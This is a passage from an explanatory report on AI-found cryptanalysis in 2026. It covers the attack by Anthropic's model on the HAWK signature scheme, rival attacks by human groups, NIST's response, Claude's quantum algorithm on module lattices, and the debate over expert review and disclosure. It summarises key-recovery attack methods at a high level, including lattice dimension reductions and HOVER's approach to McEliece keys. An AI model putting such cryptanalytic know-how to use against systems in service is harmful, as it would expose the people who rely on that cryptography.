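| | Made public | Shape of the lattice | SVP dimension | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducas | 2023 | Z^(2n) | n + 1 | 513 | 1,025 |
| Luo | by 30 July 2026 | Z^a ⊕ √2·Z^b ⊕ 2Z | 3n/4 + 1 | 385 | 769 |
| Mureau and Pellet-Mary | 30 July 2026 | Z^(n+1) ⊕ √2·Z^(n/2−1) | 3n/4 + 1 | 385 | 769 |
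| Straznickas and Weis | 28 July 2026 | Z^(n/2+1) ⊕ √2·Z^(n/2−1) | n/2 + 1 | 257 | 513 |

One SVP call for HAWK-512 takes about 2¹⁵⁰ steps in dimension 513, 2¹¹² in dimension 385 and 2⁷⁵ in dimension 257, by the rule of thumb that a call in dimension β takes 2^(0.292β) steps. HAWK's designers based their security estimate on blocksize 452, or about 2¹³² steps.

Even the weaker attacks would have been serious, because going from 452 to 385 removes about 20 bits from each call, and HAWK-512 had been only seven bits above the threshold for NIST's lowest category. HAWK-512 would probably have fallen below that threshold within days even if Anthropic had published nothing.

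Mureau and Pellet-Mary found it striking that all three new attacks led to lattices of nearly the same shape, and suspected hidden similarities. Two of the attacks are visibly linked, because the conjugation-only version of Straznickas and Weis's attack gives a lattice of exactly the same shape as the French attack's. Conjugation is also built into the quaternions, where moving j past a number conjugates that number. The improvement from 385 to 257 comes from the map τ, which sends ζ to −ζ.

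### How close the other groups were

These results make Anthropic's attack seem less isolated. The papers of 2024 and 2025 had brought HAWK's keys within reach, and several groups noticed this at about the same time. Leiden University's article mentioned similar results by humans, probably those of Mureau and Pellet-Mary.

The other attacks do not show that somebody else was about to find Anthropic's version. None of the other groups used τ, and none got below dimension 385. Once Anthropic's attack was public, nobody could show that they would have found τ on their own. There is also no sign that the model borrowed from the other groups. Anthropic had sent out its attack before the date on the GPT-5.6 draft and a month before the French paper, and the June preprint took a different approach.

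In the forum message that Saarinen reproduces, Cong Ling, who co-wrote that preprint, says his team had presented an algorithm at Eurocrypt 2026 that halves the dimension of a short-vector problem for quaternion ideals. This potentially reduces HAWK key recovery to SVP in dimension n for a special class of lattices. For HAWK-512, the dimension would be 512, almost the same as Ducas's 513, although the extra structure of those lattices might help an attacker.

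Ling concluded that AI had outpaced the team on both projects. That is fair for the work on dimension, where Anthropic's result is twice as good. For the guessing attack, AI helped other people find the error but did not produce a faster version.

### August 2026

On 3 August, Straznickas and Weis submitted their paper to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a preprint server, with the dimension and gate counts unchanged. The same day, Mureau and Pellet-Mary added an overview of their method but did not change the theorem. They left open whether the three attacks could be combined into a stronger one.

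Saarinen's timeline of HAWK, from a talk on 16 August, ends with the withdrawal and lists no better attack. The timeline is incomplete, since it omits both attacks that reached dimension 385.

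## August to December 2026: consequences for standards and for expert review

HAWK's withdrawal left NIST's search for additional signature schemes with eight candidates, none based on lattices. Two later announcements made the HAWK attack look less like an isolated case. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by Claude, on the type of lattice problem that NIST's main standards rely on, although the attack is far too slow to threaten those standards. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet already uses.

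### NIST's third round without lattices

NIST still includes HAWK in its list of third-round candidates, updated on 13 October, but notes that HAWK's team has withdrawn it. NIST gives no reasons there and does not mention AI. Of the other eight schemes, MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and UOV rely on the difficulty of solving quadratic equations in many unknowns. With MQOM, SDitH and FAEST, the signer proves knowledge of a secret without revealing it. SQIsign uses maps between elliptic curves.

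The loss does little harm to the round's main purpose, since NIST had mostly wanted alternatives to lattices. It matters more to makers of small devices, who had hoped for compact signatures without floating-point arithmetic. Falcon needs that arithmetic for signing, and Fernandez reports that its standard was still in preparation in late October. ML-DSA needs only integer arithmetic, but its signatures are much longer.

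In May, NIST had warned that HAWK and SQIsign relied on relatively novel assumptions. The HAWK attack does not affect SQIsign's mathematics, but it shows that the warning deserved to be taken seriously.

NIST's list does not include a repaired version of HAWK. The designers had already rejected the simple repairs as uncompetitive, and moving to a number system without the extra involution would only partly protect the scheme. Since NIST's deadline for submissions passed in 2023, a redesigned scheme would probably have to wait for another call.

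### AI as a reviewer

Saarinen gave his talk on AI and cryptanalysis on 16 August, at a workshop in Santa Barbara. He was optimistic about the long run because AI can't find flaws that don't exist. He distinguished the new work from older experiments in which researchers trained a neural network on plaintexts, ciphertexts or keys and then tried to use it to recover a key. A language model can instead analyze the algorithm, propose an attack and write the program to carry it out.

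Saarinen's own example concerns McEliece, an encryption system from 1978 based on error-correcting codes. His AI experiments led to HOVER, an extension of a published attack. HOVER extracts a set of algebraic relations from the public key and uses linear algebra to find every matrix that maps this set into itself. Under suitable conditions, these matrices form a hidden number system that reveals secret directions, so the attacker doesn't have to search for them. The HAWK attack likewise begins by turning a hidden structure into linear equations.

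HOVER recovered the keys for five public challenges that would have earned $50,000 in prizes two years earlier. The highest-numbered, TII-252, took six minutes and 15 seconds on a laptop. When the contest closed in May 2024, the highest-numbered challenge anyone had solved was TII-83. The jump from 83 to 252 overstates the progress, because the labels measure how much work a crude brute-force search would take. HOVER also works only for particular parameters, and Saarinen does not present it as an attack on Classic McEliece, the version meant for real use.

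AI can also help reject false attacks. In August, Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Saarinen tried to formalise Simon's work and found that at least two of its lemmas looked wrong. According to Fernandez, Daniel Apon had found a gap in one of those lemmas within days. Nine days after the draft became public, three other researchers published a proof that the algorithm could not work as claimed, and the proof checker Lean verified their main bound. Simon has not withdrawn the claim.

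Such checking may become the main constraint on research. Saarinen notes that some conference papers now have 50-page appendices of proofs that reviewers don't have to read. He expects conferences to start requiring machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's key contribution. In his own work, he has models from different companies check one another's output because they were trained differently. This is sensible, but models trained on the same literature may still overlook the same problems.

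He also wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, and compares keeping American models closed to the US government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s. In HAWK's case, few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, so other designers could not test their schemes in the same way.

Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic announced CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark it built with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin. The benchmark packages many ciphers so that it is easy to test language models on them. It is meant to let more people measure what models can do, and Anthropic plans to use it to track models' progress. The announcement includes no scores.

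Anthropic reported some preliminary attacks on individual ciphers. The best previous attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ plaintexts and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, and improved attacks on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten. These attacks don't break the full versions of LEA or Serpent. As with HAWK-256, anyone with the program could check the LEA attack by trying it on a random key.

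Other AI-assisted results have been purely theoretical. Three researchers in China used OpenAI's models to propose ideas and draft derivations for *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*. Their algorithms recover secrets in time 2^(O(n/ln ln n)), which for large enough n is faster than any attack whose exponent grows in proportion to n. But ln ln n grows slowly, from about 1.9 when n is 1,024 to 2.6 when n is a million, and the researchers do not claim to have weakened any scheme at its current size.

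### Claude's quantum attack on structured lattices

The result of 30 November is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, the structured kind that HAWK, ML-KEM and ML-DSA all use. The problems include some versions of learning with errors. Unreleased Claude models found the algorithm, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), made up of 21 cryptographers, reviewed it before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(O(log n)), known as quasi-polynomial time, when the module rank (the number of polynomials in each vector) is fixed and the ring degree n grows. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, doubling n from 512 to 1,024 would raise the number of steps from 2⁸¹ to 2¹⁰⁰, whereas for an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps it would square the number. The true number of steps is much higher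 than in this illustration because it also rises steeply with the rank. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise the rank to reach higher security levels, so the attack's slow growth in n doesn't help against their larger versions. Even for their smallest versions, CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best attacks already known.

The HAWK attack, by contrast, runs on ordinary computers and greatly reduces the computation needed to recover a key at HAWK's proposed key sizes, but longer keys would restore the lost security. The quantum attack in principle makes that remedy less effective, because security then grows much more slowly with n, but it affects no scheme in use. CIRG does not mention HAWK, but HAWK's rank was always 2 and its larger versions differed mainly in n. If the quantum algorithm covers HAWK's problem, larger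 keys would have added less protection against quantum computers than its designers expected.

According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026), Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, but three companion papers strengthened its confidence in unstructured ones. Lean checked 132 of the main statements in the four papers, but readers still have to judge whether the formal statements match the written ones.

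Before the paper came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that standards bodies had taken a needless risk by choosing structured lattices to get smaller keys. In an update that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation needed for higher ranks. HAWK supports his general point, but it could not simply have dropped its structure, because its public key would have been far too large.

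CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since much smaller quantum computers would be enough to break the older systems. It also urges NIST to prioritise public-key schemes based on diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. The eight remaining signature candidates fit that advice well. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), by a security researcher at Trail of Bits, advises organisations already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce worse mistakes. NIST had not commented when Ryan wrote on 1 December, but two days later it issued a statement on the implications of recent research for cryptographic security (NIST, 2026).

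### Did expert review work?

A few days after HAWK was withdrawn, Wetmore (2026) called the attack good news in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, because the evaluation process had worked as intended. Public competitions exist to expose weak schemes before anyone depends on them. Wetmore works for Entrust, which sells products for managing cryptography, but Anthropic took a similar view.

Public review supplied most of what the attack needed, including the theorem on extra symmetries and a small version of HAWK to test it on, and Mythos Preview added what was missing. This is a better argument than the timing alone for the view that the attack was part of public review rather than evidence that the review had failed.

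Researchers also often broke schemes late in the standards process before AI took part. Fernandez recalls SIKE, which had reached the fourth round of NIST's main competition, and the signature scheme Rainbow, which was a finalist. Ward Beullens broke Rainbow in 2022 with an attack that took an average of 53 hours on a laptop. NIST's long process gave researchers time to find both flaws.

The opposing argument is that experts reviewed HAWK for two years and missed a flaw that a model found in 60 hours, even though specialists had known for a year what to look for. If they missed this flaw, they could have missed similar ones in other schemes.

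The more often expert review misses flaws, the less a scheme's survival shows about its security. Suppose a new scheme has an even chance of containing a serious flaw. If review would find such a flaw 90 per cent of the time, a scheme that survives has about a 9 per cent chance of being flawed. If review would find it only half the time, the chance is 33 per cent. The HAWK case doesn't establish the real detection rate, but it is a reason to lower our estimate, especially for problems that few people have studied.

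Problems with HAWK's assumptions had also given reason to expect more surprises, although none of them was an attack on the keys. Saarinen observes that the scheme's proofs became more rigorous between 2022 and 2025 while the hardness assumptions beneath them became less clean. The designers had to patch omSVP, and they relied on an increasingly specific version of module-LIP.

The standardization process prevented harm, but surviving it was weaker evidence of security than people had assumed. The second point matters more for future decisions, because schemes eventually leave the competition and people start to use them. Reviewers are also better at checking a written argument than at finding a new one. They exposed the error in Simon's proof within days, but in HAWK's case they had no written argument to check.

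This lesson also applies to old assumptions, because age is reassuring only if capable people or models have spent those years looking for attacks in the right places. McEliece is nearly five decades old, yet Fernandez describes a series of new attacks on its structure between 2024 and 2026. The lowest estimates put key recovery at about 2⁸⁹ to 2¹²⁸ operations per run of the main computation, depending on the key size and the method of counting. These estimates rely on assumptions that researchers have tested only on small keys, but the German security agency BSI has advised against new deployments.

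AI could make a scheme's survival better evidence of its security if companies also reported their failed attacks. CIRG asks AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic did some of this in November, when it reported finding no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counted the findings on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence of their security.

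### When the flawed system is already in use

The HAWK attack had been easy to disclose because nobody used the scheme. In July, Anthropic left open how researchers should respond if a model found an attack with immediate consequences for real systems, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

The November result was harder to keep secret, although it posed no immediate threat. Anthropic had shared it with several members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had also received a briefing, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Anyone who guessed the title could confirm it by computing the hash, and Michael DeBono used AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched. Aaronson, who had been criticised for discussing the rumours, wrote that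 he didn't understand why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours began to spread.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a practical answer to the July question in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had reported these privately to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November lattice papers. Their remedy is to adopt post-quantum cryptography, so the affected systems are presumably among those it replaces, such as RSA and elliptic curves.

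On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called for an immediate transition. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies had joined the call. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent.

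There is a good case for withholding the details. No patch can fix a flaw in the mathematics, and replacing the affected systems takes years, so a published method could help attackers long before everyone had replaced them. But secrecy prevents outside cryptographers from checking how serious the flaws are. Anyone could test the HAWK attack, but here the public has to rely on two companies and one government, although people all over the world use the same cryptography.

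Secrecy may not last long either. Other groups were attacking HAWK in the same weeks as Anthropic, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. The two companies had expected to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.
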